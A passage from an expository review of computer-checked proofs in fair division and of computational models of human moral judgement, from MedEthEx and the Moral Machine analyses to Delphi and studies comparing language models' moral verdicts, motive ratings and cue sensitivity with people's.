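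AI has since made such work much faster. In *EFX Need Not Exist*, Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026) settled a well-known question about fairness. Some envy may be unavoidable when people share goods that cannot be split, so a natural demand is that nobody should still envy another person's share after any single item is removed from it. The question was whether this demand can always be met. The researchers wrote the problem as a formula that is satisfiable only if a counterexample exists, and checked the translation with the proof assistant Lean. They used a SAT solver to prove that three people can always meet the demand with seven goods. The proof led them to a counterexample with eight goods, and they then found a version that a person can check by hand. The counterexample involves goods whose values overlap. If the value of a share is simply the sum of its items' values, the question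 is still open for four or more people.

Language models have also begun to supply ideas. *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (2026) concerns whether one can always elect a committee that no sufficiently large group of voters would have reason to replace. Neither the researchers nor one of OpenAI's models could extend the proof from five types of voter to six, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found the missing step. Another OpenAI model, working alone, wrote a Lean version of the result for up to five types in about ten hours.

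Thomas's reconstruction of Arrhenius fills only a dozen pages, so a computer-checked version should be quite feasible, though none seems to have appeared. Checking the sixth proof in Lean would probably have revealed the mistake in it. Lean cannot be used to detect whether an axiom differs from what its author meant, and people are slow to check this themselves. *EconCSLib* (2026) is a library of research papers in economics and computation that AI has helped translate into Lean. For most of the papers it lists, nobody had yet reviewed whether the formal statements match the originals.

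### Experts in implications

Arrhenius's theorems are knowledge that philosophers can offer even if their moral verdicts are no better than other people's. *How moral philosophers can help society* (Mintz-Woo 2025) distinguishes strong moral experts, who know which moral theory is correct and draw true conclusions from it, from weak moral experts, who know several theories that might be correct and can reliably work out what follows from each. Mintz-Woo argues that philosophers are well placed to be weak experts. Nobody can reliably identify strong experts, since philosophers with the same information still disagree.

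The order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found fit this view. Mintz-Woo accepts that philosophers may be as biased as anyone else, but thinks the biases affect their judgements about what is right more than their ability to check an argument. He cites evidence that people who have studied philosophy reason better, whether because of their training or because good reasoners choose the subject. His view seems plausible for formal proofs, where everyone can be shown a mistake like the one Thomas found. It is less clear for informal arguments, since in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study the order of the cases also seemed to affect which general principles philosophers endorsed.

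Mintz-Woo argues that philosophers should publish what each theory implies and let the public weigh the results against their own values. On this view, someone who learns of Thomas's proof can decide whether to give up dominance addition, inequality aversion or the belief that the repugnant conclusion is false, and a philosopher's preference among these deserves no special weight. But any set of premises has endless implications, most of them trivial. Mintz-Woo expects a weak expert to pick out the important ones, and counts an argument as important when it bears on our intuitions in surprising ways. To do that well, philosophers need to know which intuitions people have, and their own may not be widely shared.

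## Learning principles from recorded judgements: medical ethics cases and the Moral Machine

Philosophers who want to know which intuitions people share can record many judgements and have a computer search them for principles. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson made an early attempt at this with only four judgements.

### A rule from four medical verdicts

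In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of seven duties, which includes keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm. Ross held that a stronger duty can override any of these in a particular case, but he gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger and left that to intuition. Anderson and colleagues wanted to derive a procedure from ethicists' verdicts.

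Their program, MedEthEx, handles one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a doctor recommended. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores how far each action satisfies or violates three duties, on a scale from +2 to −2. Accepting a refusal scores +2 for autonomy if the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if it rests on a misunderstanding, outside pressure, pain or irrational fear.

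In one case, a patient with a probably fatal infection refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it, because of long-standing religious beliefs. The ethicist judges that the doctor should accept the refusal.

| | Preventing harm | Improving quality of life | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Difference | −4 | −4 | +3 |

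MedEthEx learned from this case and three others.

- A patient has heard false rumours about a medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus. The doctor should accept the refusal.
- A patient with incurable cancer is convinced that he is free of it, and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. The doctor should try again.
- A patient with a large growth on his face has become depressed and refuses simple surgery that could transform his life. The doctor should try again.

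The program uses *inductive logic programming*, which searches for a logical rule that covers all the true examples of a relation and none of the false ones. Here the relation is "this action is ethically preferable to that one". Each verdict supplies a true example, and swapping the two actions supplies a false one. The learned rule has four clauses, each of which sets a minimum for the three differences, and an action is preferable if it satisfies any clause. One clause requires only an autonomy difference of at least 3, which settles the antibiotic case. Under the full rule, a doctor should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would either cause any preventable harm or seriously reduce the patient's quality of life.

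The possible harm and the loss of quality of life can each be absent, moderate or severe. The decision is either fully autonomous or not, which makes 18 kinds of case. Under the rule, the doctor should accept the refusal in all nine where the decision is fully autonomous. The table shows the rule's results for the other nine, with an asterisk for each training case.

| Harm from refusing | No loss of quality of life | Some loss | Severe loss |
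|---|---|---|---|
| None | accept | accept* | try again* |
| Some | try again | try again* | try again |
| Severe | try again | try again | try again |

Anderson and colleagues think this supports Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to do good. The four training verdicts do not establish that, because they also fit a rule that gives harm and benefit equal weight. Under this rule, harm and loss of quality of life are each scored 0, 1 or 2, and the doctor should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if the total is at least 2. The two rules disagree about only one of the 18 kinds of case, in which refusing causes some harm and no loss of quality of life, and that was not a training case.

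Anderson and colleagues chose logical clauses because fixed numerical weights could not represent the relations between the duties. In the cancer patient's case, differences of 2 in harm and 2 in benefit outweigh a difference of 2 in autonomy. When a patient refuses the antibiotic, the harm and benefit differences double to 4 each, yet a difference of only 3 in autonomy outweighs them. This problem depends on the scale, since fixed weights would fit all four verdicts if accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +5 instead of +2. *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* describes a later medical adviser that does use weights. It represents a case as a network in which weighted causal links connect facts, such as whether the patient is of age, with principles such as beneficence.

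Much of the moral judgement happens before the program starts. An ethicist who thought the religious patient was acting on an irrational fear would score his refusal as less than fully autonomous, and under the same rule, the doctor should then try again.

### Adding duties and testing the rules

MedEthEx used a fixed list of duties, but *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) allows the list to grow. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. If both verdicts are correct, the ethicist must then add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale. Stich likewise asked his students to name the difference between eating pigs and eating babies.

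From one set of six cases, GenEth learned a five-clause rule for when a car should take control from its human driver. One clause favours whichever action does more to keep the car in its lane, and another favours whichever does more to protect people from imminent harm. If a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car would hit the child by taking control and keeping to its lane, the first clause favours taking control and the second favours leaving the driver in control. The rule therefore ranks each action above the other. It is consistent only on the six cases that produced it. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases cannot cover everything, and adding this one would make the program repair the rule. GenEth thus automates the piecemeal method's amendments, but somebody still has to think of the counterexamples.

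To test the rules, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 questions from four fields. The ethicists gave the same answer as the system 123 times out of 140, or 88 per cent. That figure overstates the rules' success, because 60 per cent of the questions were training cases and one of the ethicists, who agreed with every answer, worked on the project. The other four agreed 95 times out of 112, or 85 per cent. There was no question on which a majority disagreed with the system. The ethicists disagreed with it most about patients who refuse treatment, the problem for which the Andersons had first built a program.

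### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected judgements from the public on a far larger scale. Visitors to its website saw pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they found more acceptable. Each session had 13 such dilemmas.

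The Moral Machine drew its victims from 20 characters, including a boy, a pregnant woman, an elderly man, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. In 12 of the 13 dilemmas, the groups differed by design in species, social value, sex, age, fitness or number. The researchers also randomly varied whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This made about 26 million possible dilemmas, not counting those with completely random groups. People in more than 200 countries made roughly 40 million decisions.

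Nobody could read through so many decisions and find the principles behind them. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) proposed a computer procedure for finding them and tried it on the 15,226,477 decisions between two groups of pedestrians.

### A readable model of the choices

Agrawal and colleagues began with a simple *choice model*, which gives each group a value and predicts that people will usually save the group with the higher one. The value is

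v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

In the first sum, lᵢ is the number of characters of type i in the group and uᵢ is the weight of each. In the second, fₘ is 1 if principle m applies to the group and 0 if it does not, and λₘ is the strength of the principle. The first version had two principles, which were penalties for a group that the car could save only by swerving and for a group that was crossing illegally. The probability that a person saves the left-hand group is

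P(left) = e^v(left) / (e^v(left) + e^v(right))

Two groups of equal value each have a 50 per cent chance, and a group whose value is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance.

Suppose a woman has a weight of 0.8 and a dog 0.2, with penalties of 0.3 for swerving and 0.9 for crossing illegally. The car is heading for a woman who is crossing illegally, and a dog is crossing legally in the other lane. The woman's value is 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.4 and the dog's is 0.2, so the model predicts that only 35 per cent of people will save the woman. These weights are invented, but the fitted model made the same kind of mistake.

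Agrawal and colleagues also trained a neural network on the same decisions. It had more than 3,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 22 in the choice model, and its design did not force it to give a character the same value on both sides of the road. It predicted decisions less well than the choice model when the sample was small, but better when it was large. So the choice model had missed some regularities in the decisions, though one could not tell what they were from the network's numbers.

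### Why the largest residuals mislead

The usual way to improve a model is to look at its largest residuals, the cases where it differs most from the data. Agrawal and colleagues argue that in a large dataset these cases are mostly noise. Let f be the true share of people who would make a certain choice in a dilemma, y the share observed and g the model's prediction. If y is f plus random noise with variance σ², the average squared residual is

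E(y − g)² = E(f − g)² + σ²

The first term on the right is the model's real error. The noise adds the same amount on average, but an investigator who looks only at the largest residuals will pick out the dilemmas where the noise happened to be largest. For example, if 10,000 dilemmas have 100 answers each and opinion on every one is evenly divided, the observed shares will typically be wrong by about five percentage points. The worst will be wrong by about 20, so a real error of ten points would rank well below the largest residuals.

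Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the choice model with the network's predictions instead of the data. If the network predicts f̂, the average squared gap is

E(f̂ − g)² = E(f − g)² + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E(f̂ − f)²

This is a better guide to the model's real error when the last two terms add up to less than σ², as they will once the network has learned from enough data. Nobody can check this condition directly, because f is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that it held once the network predicted better than the choice model. They called the method *scientific regret minimization* because it corrects a model only for errors that it could have avoided. If the network and the choice model are wrong in the same way, the method misses the error, because there is no gap between them to investigate.

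The table gives the largest residual of each kind. Both dilemmas set humans against animals.

| | Answers | People who killed the humans | Choice model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between model and data | 649 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 16.8% |
| Largest gap between model and network | 2,541 | 30.1% | 69.9% | 27.2% |

In the first dilemma, the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and the alternative was to kill a dog and three cats. Almost everyone appears to have chosen to kill the people. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, and in each of them only 11 to 26 per cent of respondents made that choice. They were right to disregard the odd result, but the random noise in their equation can't explain it. If the true share were about 17 per cent, 649 independent answers would almost never miss it by more than five points, let alone 80. Something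 else must have gone wrong, such as a recording fault or a few visitors answering repeatedly, and the network helped because it had learned from the other dilemmas.

The second dilemma shows a real fault in the choice model. A person is crossing illegally in front of the car, and an animal is crossing legally in the other lane. In the model, the two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal, as in the example of the woman and the dog, but most people saved the person. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the model also needed a principle of saving humans over animals regardless of the signal and the lane.

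### How much the corrections added

The network shows where the choice model is wrong, but a person still has to identify and name what the errors have in common. Agrawal and colleagues did this in four rounds. They first added six comparisons between groups, such as humans against animals and old against young, and then finer ones, such as doctors against other people. In the last two rounds, they let the strength of each comparison depend on the car's lane, the crossing signal or both. They tested every model on dilemmas it had not been trained on.

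| Model | Share of decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Only the two penalties | 0.630 |
| Utilitarian: only the characters' weights | 0.719 |
| Hybrid: weights and penalties | 0.756 |
| With six comparisons between groups | 0.760 |
| With finer comparisons | 0.764 |
| With two-way combinations | 0.764 |
| With three-way combinations | 0.768 |
| Neural network | 0.768 |
| Ceiling | 0.804 |

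The ceiling is the score for always predicting what most people chose in each dilemma. No model can reach 1, because people disagree. The true ceiling is probably lower than 0.804, because Agrawal and colleagues used the same decisions to work out the majority choices and to score them as predictions. For example, if only one person answered a dilemma, the prediction for it is bound to be right.

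The final choice model predicted as accurately as the network. A more conventional method, which started with over 1,500 features and combinations and discarded those that made no clear difference, did worse, at 0.758. But most of the final model's success came from the hybrid version, which had 22 weights. The four rounds of correction added 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, or about 180,000 decisions in 15 million, and raised the number of weights to more than 200.

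The model's many weights make it harder to read, because a reader cannot interpret one without finding every other weight that applies to the same dilemma. For example, people saved an old man over a dog 66 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the lane and the signal, even though the model gives the dog a higher weight (0.333) than the old man (0.271). The model still predicts this preference correctly because a separate principle, with a weight of 1.034, favours humans over animals.

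### Three experiments

A search through millions of decisions also risks overfitting, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of the patterns they had found on 2,086 new participants recruited online. They registered their predictions in advance.

- *Criminals.* Participants chose between a dog and a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal less often than each of the others in all 18 comparisons, by 11 to 28 per cent, and every difference was statistically significant.
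- *Children who break the law.* In the Moral Machine data, people saved a girl who was crossing illegally in front of the car over an old woman 66 per cent of the time. When each of them had an adult woman beside her, the figure fell to 53 per cent. The choice model had predicted no change, because the same adult on both sides cancels out. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children for crossing illegally but not the adults with them. In the experiment, three of the four differences they predicted were significant, and so was one of eight that they had predicted would not be.
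- *The benefit of the doubt.* Some crossings had no signal, so nobody could tell whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. When the car was heading for a woman and the alternative was a man, participants saved her 55 per cent of the time, close to the average of 50 per cent for legal and illegal crossings. When it was heading for the man, they saved him only 14 per cent of the time, well below the corresponding average of 25 per cent. They seemed to assume that he was crossing illegally. The same happened with large people and athletes, and all eight predictions about significance were correct.

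The count makes the second result look more secure than it is. In the experiment's results table, participants saved children who were crossing illegally *more* often when an adult was with them, which reverses the original pattern. For example, they saved boys in the car's path 71 per cent of the time with an adult and 64 per cent without one. Swapped column headings would explain this, but if the headings are right, the experiment contradicts the claim.

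### An accurate principle that many would reject

The finding about criminals, which Agrawal and colleagues call dehumanisation, has the best support of the three. Their model already gave criminals a low weight, which they think covers any wish to punish them and any belief that society is better off without them. It still made mistakes when the choice was between a criminal and an animal, until they stopped applying the principle that favours humans to criminals and gave them a separate feature. They infer that people deny criminals a protection they give other humans.

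"Withhold" is too strong for the second group of participants, those in the experiment, because most of them saved the criminal over a dog, though less often than they saved an ordinary man. They saved the criminal 63 to 78 per cent of the time and the man 81 to 91 per cent. On the Moral Machine website, the figures were 37 to 56 per cent for the criminal and 66 to 85 per cent for the man. Calling this pattern "dehumanisation" is also a claim about people's minds, not just about their choices.

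The principle does describe the choices accurately, though, including those of new people. Many would reject it as a principle for action, since a car that followed it would consider a person's criminal record when deciding whether to run over that person or a dog. Some of the people whose choices produced the principle might also reject it if they saw it written down, as people did with the distinction between pushing a man and dropping him through a trapdoor, but Agrawal and colleagues did not ask them. By Rawls's standards, they have described people's judgements without finding out which ones people would keep on reflection.

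Principles learned from past decisions may include biases. *Computational ethics*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, discusses hospitals with too few beds and ventilators in an epidemic. Clinicians often decide who gets them by implicit principles that they may be unaware of and that vary between clinicians. An algorithm could find these principles in records of their decisions. Some might be sound criteria that nobody had written down, and others mere biases. The paper leaves ethicists and clinicians, advised by the public, to tell the two apart. That seems right, because nothing in the records would mark the difference.

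### What the data cannot contain

Every model of this kind can use only the features its designers recorded. When Agrawal and colleagues examined the first set of errors, they found that species and age mattered, two of the six differences that Awad and colleagues had built into the dilemmas. Finding them again shows that the method works, but it reveals little about which features people would consider important if they could suggest their own. The designers also decided in advance to class homeless people and criminals as having low social value, and doctors and executives as having high social value. They said these classes reflected a widespread perception, which they did not endorse.

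The fifteen million decisions also provide no evidence about whether it is worse to use a person as a means, which is the main subject of the trolley literature. Whichever way the car goes, the deaths are a side effect, and nobody's body is needed to stop the car. The website offered the switch, footbridge and loop cases on a separate page, but Awad and colleagues left those answers out of their main analysis.

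Visitors also had to choose one of the two outcomes, so someone who believes that a car should never consider a person's sex could not say so, and had to choose whether the man or the woman died. Such a person might toss a coin, always let the car stay on course, or follow a slight preference that they would be ashamed to see in a law. The model turns that slight preference into a weight, just as it does a firm conviction. Visitors chose only the more acceptable outcome, so their answers don't show whether they thought that both were permissible, or that both were wrong.

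Averaging creates a different problem. Suppose half of the visitors always save whoever is crossing legally, and the other half always save the younger person. If a child is crossing legally and an old man illegally, everyone saves the child. If the child is crossing illegally and the old man legally, the visitors split evenly. A model fitted to all the decisions together will give age and legality equal weight, as if each visitor cared about both and could not decide in the second case, although each cares about only one and has a definite answer. Adding more visitors of the same kinds would not reveal the mistake, but it would show up if each person's decisions were compared across several dilemmas.

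The finding about criminals is open to the same doubt. When the car was heading for a criminal who was crossing legally, and the alternative was a dog, exactly half of the choices on the website saved the criminal. Perhaps most people think the two matter about equally. Or perhaps half of them would save any human over any dog, and the other half would never save a criminal. Both would produce the same average, but in the second case the principle that best fits the public as a whole is one that nobody holds.

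### Two newer models

Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, tried to get readable principles out of moral judgements by using a neural network small enough to inspect. It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with only two layers and about 104,000 adjustable numbers. Its input is the type and number of characters on each side of a dilemma. It correctly predicted 77 per cent of decisions on held-out Moral Machine dilemmas. This is close to what Agrawal and colleagues achieved, but the two figures come from different selections of the data, so they do not show which model is better.

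To find out what the network had learned, Goel and colleagues gave it 20,000 artificial dilemmas and measured how much each character's presence changed its choice. Adding a pregnant woman to a group raised the probability that the network would save that group by 12 percentage points, a baby in a stroller by 11 and a girl by 9. A criminal lowered it by 10 points, an old woman by 6, a cat by 5 and a homeless person by 4. Ordinary men and women made almost no difference.

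This ranking is easier to understand than 200 weights, but it has the same weakness. It puts an old woman slightly below a cat, though people would usually spare the old woman over the cat if they judged that pair as they judged the old man and the dog. Averaging over many kinds of dilemma hides a principle that matters only when the choice is between humans and animals.

Goel and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that produce its preferences. The first layer mattered most for the difference between criminals and other people, and the second for the difference between humans and animals. They identified 45 of the 256 units in one part of the second layer that seemed to help compute the overall score of each group. Disabling these units reduced the network's agreement with the score only from 92.1 to 90.8 per cent, so most of the computation must happen elsewhere. These results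 might help an engineer remove a bias from the network, but they are not evidence about how people make such choices, since another network could make the same predictions with a different internal arrangement.

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, looked for circumstances that make people more or less willing to accept an act, rather than ranking victims as the Moral Machine models do. They wrote 300 short scenarios about six acts: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, lying to support someone, lying for self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. They asked 101 people whether they blamed the person who did the act, supported them or felt neutral. Their program, COMETH, groups scenarios about the same act that drew a similar mixture of answers. A language model then lists circumstances that the scenarios in each group share, and the program learns how much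 each circumstance counts. For euthanasia, explicit consent moved a scenario towards the group that people supported.

Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH predicted the majority's answer about 60 per cent of the time, roughly twice as often as language models that judged the scenarios directly. Their detailed results show a smaller advantage, with averages of about 59 per cent for COMETH and 44 per cent for the language models. COMETH's accuracy varied greatly between acts. It was about 89 per cent for killing to protect someone, but only 31 per cent for lying out of self-interest, no better than guessing among three answers.

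Letting a language model propose the features avoids a fixed list, but the model can still describe a scenario wrongly. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents supported the farmer and 18 per cent blamed him. The program recorded a rural barn, a late-night setting and an "armed attacker". If that means the stranger, the language model made it up, because nothing in the scenario indicates that he had a weapon or attacked anyone. Someone who read only the features would think that most respondents had excused shooting an armed attacker rather than a man walking towards a barn.

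## Language models as stand-ins for human judges

Mikhail's rules work only after somebody has turned a story into an act tree, and the Moral Machine models work only on a list of characters and signals. *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* identifies this as a general limit of readable models, which need a formal description of each case and cannot process ordinary language. A language model can take any case described in words. An investigator could ask one about all 1,024 combinations of the ten trolley features in an afternoon, then reword the questions and ask again. They could also inspect and alter the numbers inside the model, which nobody can do with a person.

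This would help in stating people's principles only if the model's verdicts depend on the same features as people's verdicts do. There are three ways to test that:

- compare the model's verdicts with people's
- compare how much each factor counts for the model and for people
- see whether they still agree on kinds of case that the model has not met before.

A model can pass the first test and fail the others. In an example with invented figures, people and a model judge four kinds of story in which someone harms one person to save several.

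| Harm in the story | People who accept the act | Model's probability of accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect, no physical contact | 75% | 75% |
| Side effect, with contact | 65% | 55% |
| Means, no physical contact | 55% | 65% |
| Means, with contact | 45% | 45% |

People and the model give the same majority verdict in every row and have the same average over the four rows. But for people, harming someone as a means lowers the score by 20 points and contact lowers it by 10, while for the model, means lowers it by 10 and contact by 20. Someone who inferred people's principle from the model's answers would therefore get the two weights backwards.

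### Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi in October 2021. Its researchers built it by training an existing language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, made by crowdworkers who were mostly educated white Americans. Delphi classed "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes the system, and *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives a later account.

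Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8 per cent of examples held back from training. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, matched them on 79.5 per cent. Delphi had an advantage because the test examples came from the same collection as its training data. The older GPT-3 improved from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent when its prompt included some examples, so part of the gap probably came from learning what kind of answer the crowdworkers gave. Everyday judgements also seem fairly easy to predict, since Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after training on a thousandth of the data, or roughly 1,700 judgements.

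Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations by adding details to simple acts, such as mowing the lawn late at night "if you live in the middle of nowhere". Delphi was 16 points more accurate than GPT-3 on these, and when a detail changed people's judgement, its judgement moved in the same direction. This is some evidence that Delphi could handle new combinations of acts and details, though the acts were familiar.

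Members of the public soon found cases Delphi could not handle. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi judged it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors also easily got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and the website added a disclaimer within days. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers as admitting that Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light when in a hurry.

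To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 213 descriptions of people with 38 human rights, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of the sentences overall, but about 6 per cent of those about people identified by wealth or class. When the sentences said that people *should* have the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of the original errors may therefore be descriptions of how the world treats poor people, rather than judgements about how it should. The researchers then used the piecemeal method again, with extra training examples in place of amendments. They collected new judgements on questions that Delphi had answered badly and retrained it, which reduced errors on the original sentences to 0.7 per cent.

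Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of Rawls's 1951 procedure. Both draw on patterns in people's judgements, but they have little else in common. Rawls accepted only considered judgements by competent judges. He wanted a few principles that a person could read and apply, whereas Delphi produces verdicts from 11 billion parameters.

### Closer agreement, different weights

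In *MoCa* (2023), Nie, Zhang and colleagues compared language models with people on stories that psychologists and philosophers had written to isolate particular factors. They collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers; 144 were about whether someone caused an outcome and 62 were about whether an act was morally permissible. Twenty-five people answered a yes-or-no question about each story, and two experts marked which factors it contained.

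The researchers labelled each story "yes", "no" or "ambiguous", where ambiguous meant that between 40 and 60 per cent of people said yes. Newer and larger models generally agreed with people more often. On the moral stories, GPT-4 did best, scoring 42 per cent, while Delphi scored 23 per cent. Both scored lower than a program that answered "ambiguous" every time, which would have scored 47 per cent because people were divided on 29 of the 62 stories. GPT-4 did better where people mostly agreed with one another. Given one story that people accepted and one that they rejected, it gave the accepted one the higher probability about 74 per cent of the time.

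Nie and colleagues calculated a factor's weight by taking the average acceptance of stories with the factor and subtracting the average for stories without it. If people accept 60 per cent of acts in which the harm is a side effect and 45 per cent of those in which it is a means, the weight is 15 points. The weights differed more than you would expect from the overall scores.

| Factor | People | Models |
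|---|---|---|
| Harm is a means or a side effect | more accepting of side effects | no model showed a clear preference |
| Agent uses personal force | less accepting | only ChatGPT and GPT-4 were also less accepting |
| Agent saves himself or herself too | more accepting | ChatGPT and GPT-4 were more accepting when the act benefited only others |
| Victim would have been harmed anyway | more accepting | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude were much more accepting than other models |

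A researcher who had used these models to study the trolley problem would have missed the distinction between means and side effects, which Hauser and colleagues found in every group of people large enough to test.

The 62 stories came from only four papers and did not contain every combination of factors, so stories with personal force may also have differed from the rest in other ways. People and models judged the same stories, so the differences between their judgments are real, but it is less certain which factor produced them. The models are also three years old.

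Later work has found that models exaggerate some human tendencies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in the Moral Machine dilemmas, larger models almost always choose what the public prefers on average, whereas people's choices are more mixed. If 70 per cent of people would spare the larger group, a model might spare it nearly every time. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that models show stronger cognitive biases than people in moral decisions, including a stronger preference for doing nothing. Nie and colleagues had also found, from reading models' explanations, that models tended to favour a passive course even when acting would save more people. A rule fitted to a model may therefore include the right factor but give it far too much weight.

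### Why the whistleblower did it

A language model that ranks acts as people do may still attribute them to different motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. The doctor either stays silent or reports the fraud to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In an earlier study by other researchers, people had rated the doctor's moral character and four possible motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher asked five language models the same questions, 800 times per model for each of two versions of the story, and told the model each time to answer as a person of a given age and gender.

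The table shows how much the average rating changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The human figures come from 125 people.

| Rating | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

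People and models both rated the doctor more favorably, and as having a stronger sense of duty, when the doctor reported the fraud. But people did not rate the doctor as any keener to help others, and they suspected more hostility. Every model rated the doctor as keener to help, and none raised its hostility ratings as much as people did. Someone who relied on the models would conclude that people admire whistleblowers for their kindness. In the human data, the admiration goes with a perceived sense of duty and some suspicion of hostility.

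Wu and Dreher also found that, among people, each extra point of perceived hostility went with a character rating about 0.14 points lower. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. But the effect is small even in people, and many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can artificially weaken such links. The difference in the motives themselves is harder to dismiss.

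The study also shows why a high correlation proves little. One model's average character ratings for the four versions correlated at 0.92 with people's, yet it gave almost the same rating to the doctor who stayed silent (4.09) and the one who went to the newspaper (4.08). Wu and Dreher describe an earlier study by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues in which the averages were almost perfectly correlated, but the model's ratings differed from people's on most scenarios.

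Their own study uses only one story, and they did not register the analysis in advance. The models it used, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were well behind the best available when the paper appeared. Newer models may do better, but a researcher would have to check the motives as well as the verdicts to find out.

### Reworded cases and small nudges

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) directly tested whether models agree with people on new cases. Models matched people's judgements on 30 scenarios from an earlier study. The researchers then changed a few words in the scenarios to alter their meaning, and the correlation fell. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, but the models rated the two about equally. People also objected to setting traps for stray cats but not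 for rats. The paper concludes that models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning.

That is a reasonable account of these failures, though it may not hold for every model, since Delphi distinguished saving a child from pleasing one. Either way, the original 30 scenarios could not have revealed the problem, because the models' training data may have included them or very similar ones.

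A model's verdict can also shift when the case stays the same. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models from five families which of two groups to save from death, first without a cue and then with one favouring either group. One cue was "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the name of the group. Across this task and two others, one about stereotypes and one about everyday dilemmas, the cues moved the rate of choosing an option by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. Repeating the questions moved it by only 1 to 2.5 points.

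Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect. A DeepSeek model choosing between five young people and six old ones usually saved the old, but when given a cue in favour of the old, it saved the young in six trials out of eight. Of the statistically significant effects in the task about saving lives, 18 per cent were reversed in this way. Models could also appear neutral without a cue but respond much more to cues favouring one side than to cues favouring the other. This was true of about 40 per cent of the neutral results in that task and in the one about stereotypes.

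Blandfort and colleagues did not test their cues on people, so their audit doesn't establish that models are less stable than people. People's verdicts also change, as the order experiments on Switch showed. But the audit does mean that asking a model a question once, in one wording, is a poor measure of its verdict. Letting the models reason first did not solve this, because it weakened the effect of emotional appeals and users' preferences but strengthened the effect of examples of earlier choices.

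### Moral foundations inside a model

If a model's answers are unreliable evidence of its principles, one might look at how it produces those answers. A model turns each text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them through a series of layers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) searched the activations of 14 models for the categories of *moral foundations theory*, a psychological theory that sorts people's moral concerns into at least five groups: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

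Researchers gave language models about 200 short scenarios for each moral foundation and, for comparison, others about breaches of ordinary social norms. To find the "care" direction, they averaged the models' activations for the care scenarios and subtracted the average for the comparison scenarios. They then fed in Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and measured how far each post's activations lay along the matching direction.

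All five directions already separated the relevant posts from a baseline of social norms in all seven models that had only been trained to predict text, the first stage of training. The gaps were modest, between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations, so the two groups of posts overlapped a great deal. Later training, which turns such a model into an assistant, changed the pattern. For example, it strengthened the care direction in one Llama model and weakened all five directions in one Qwen model.

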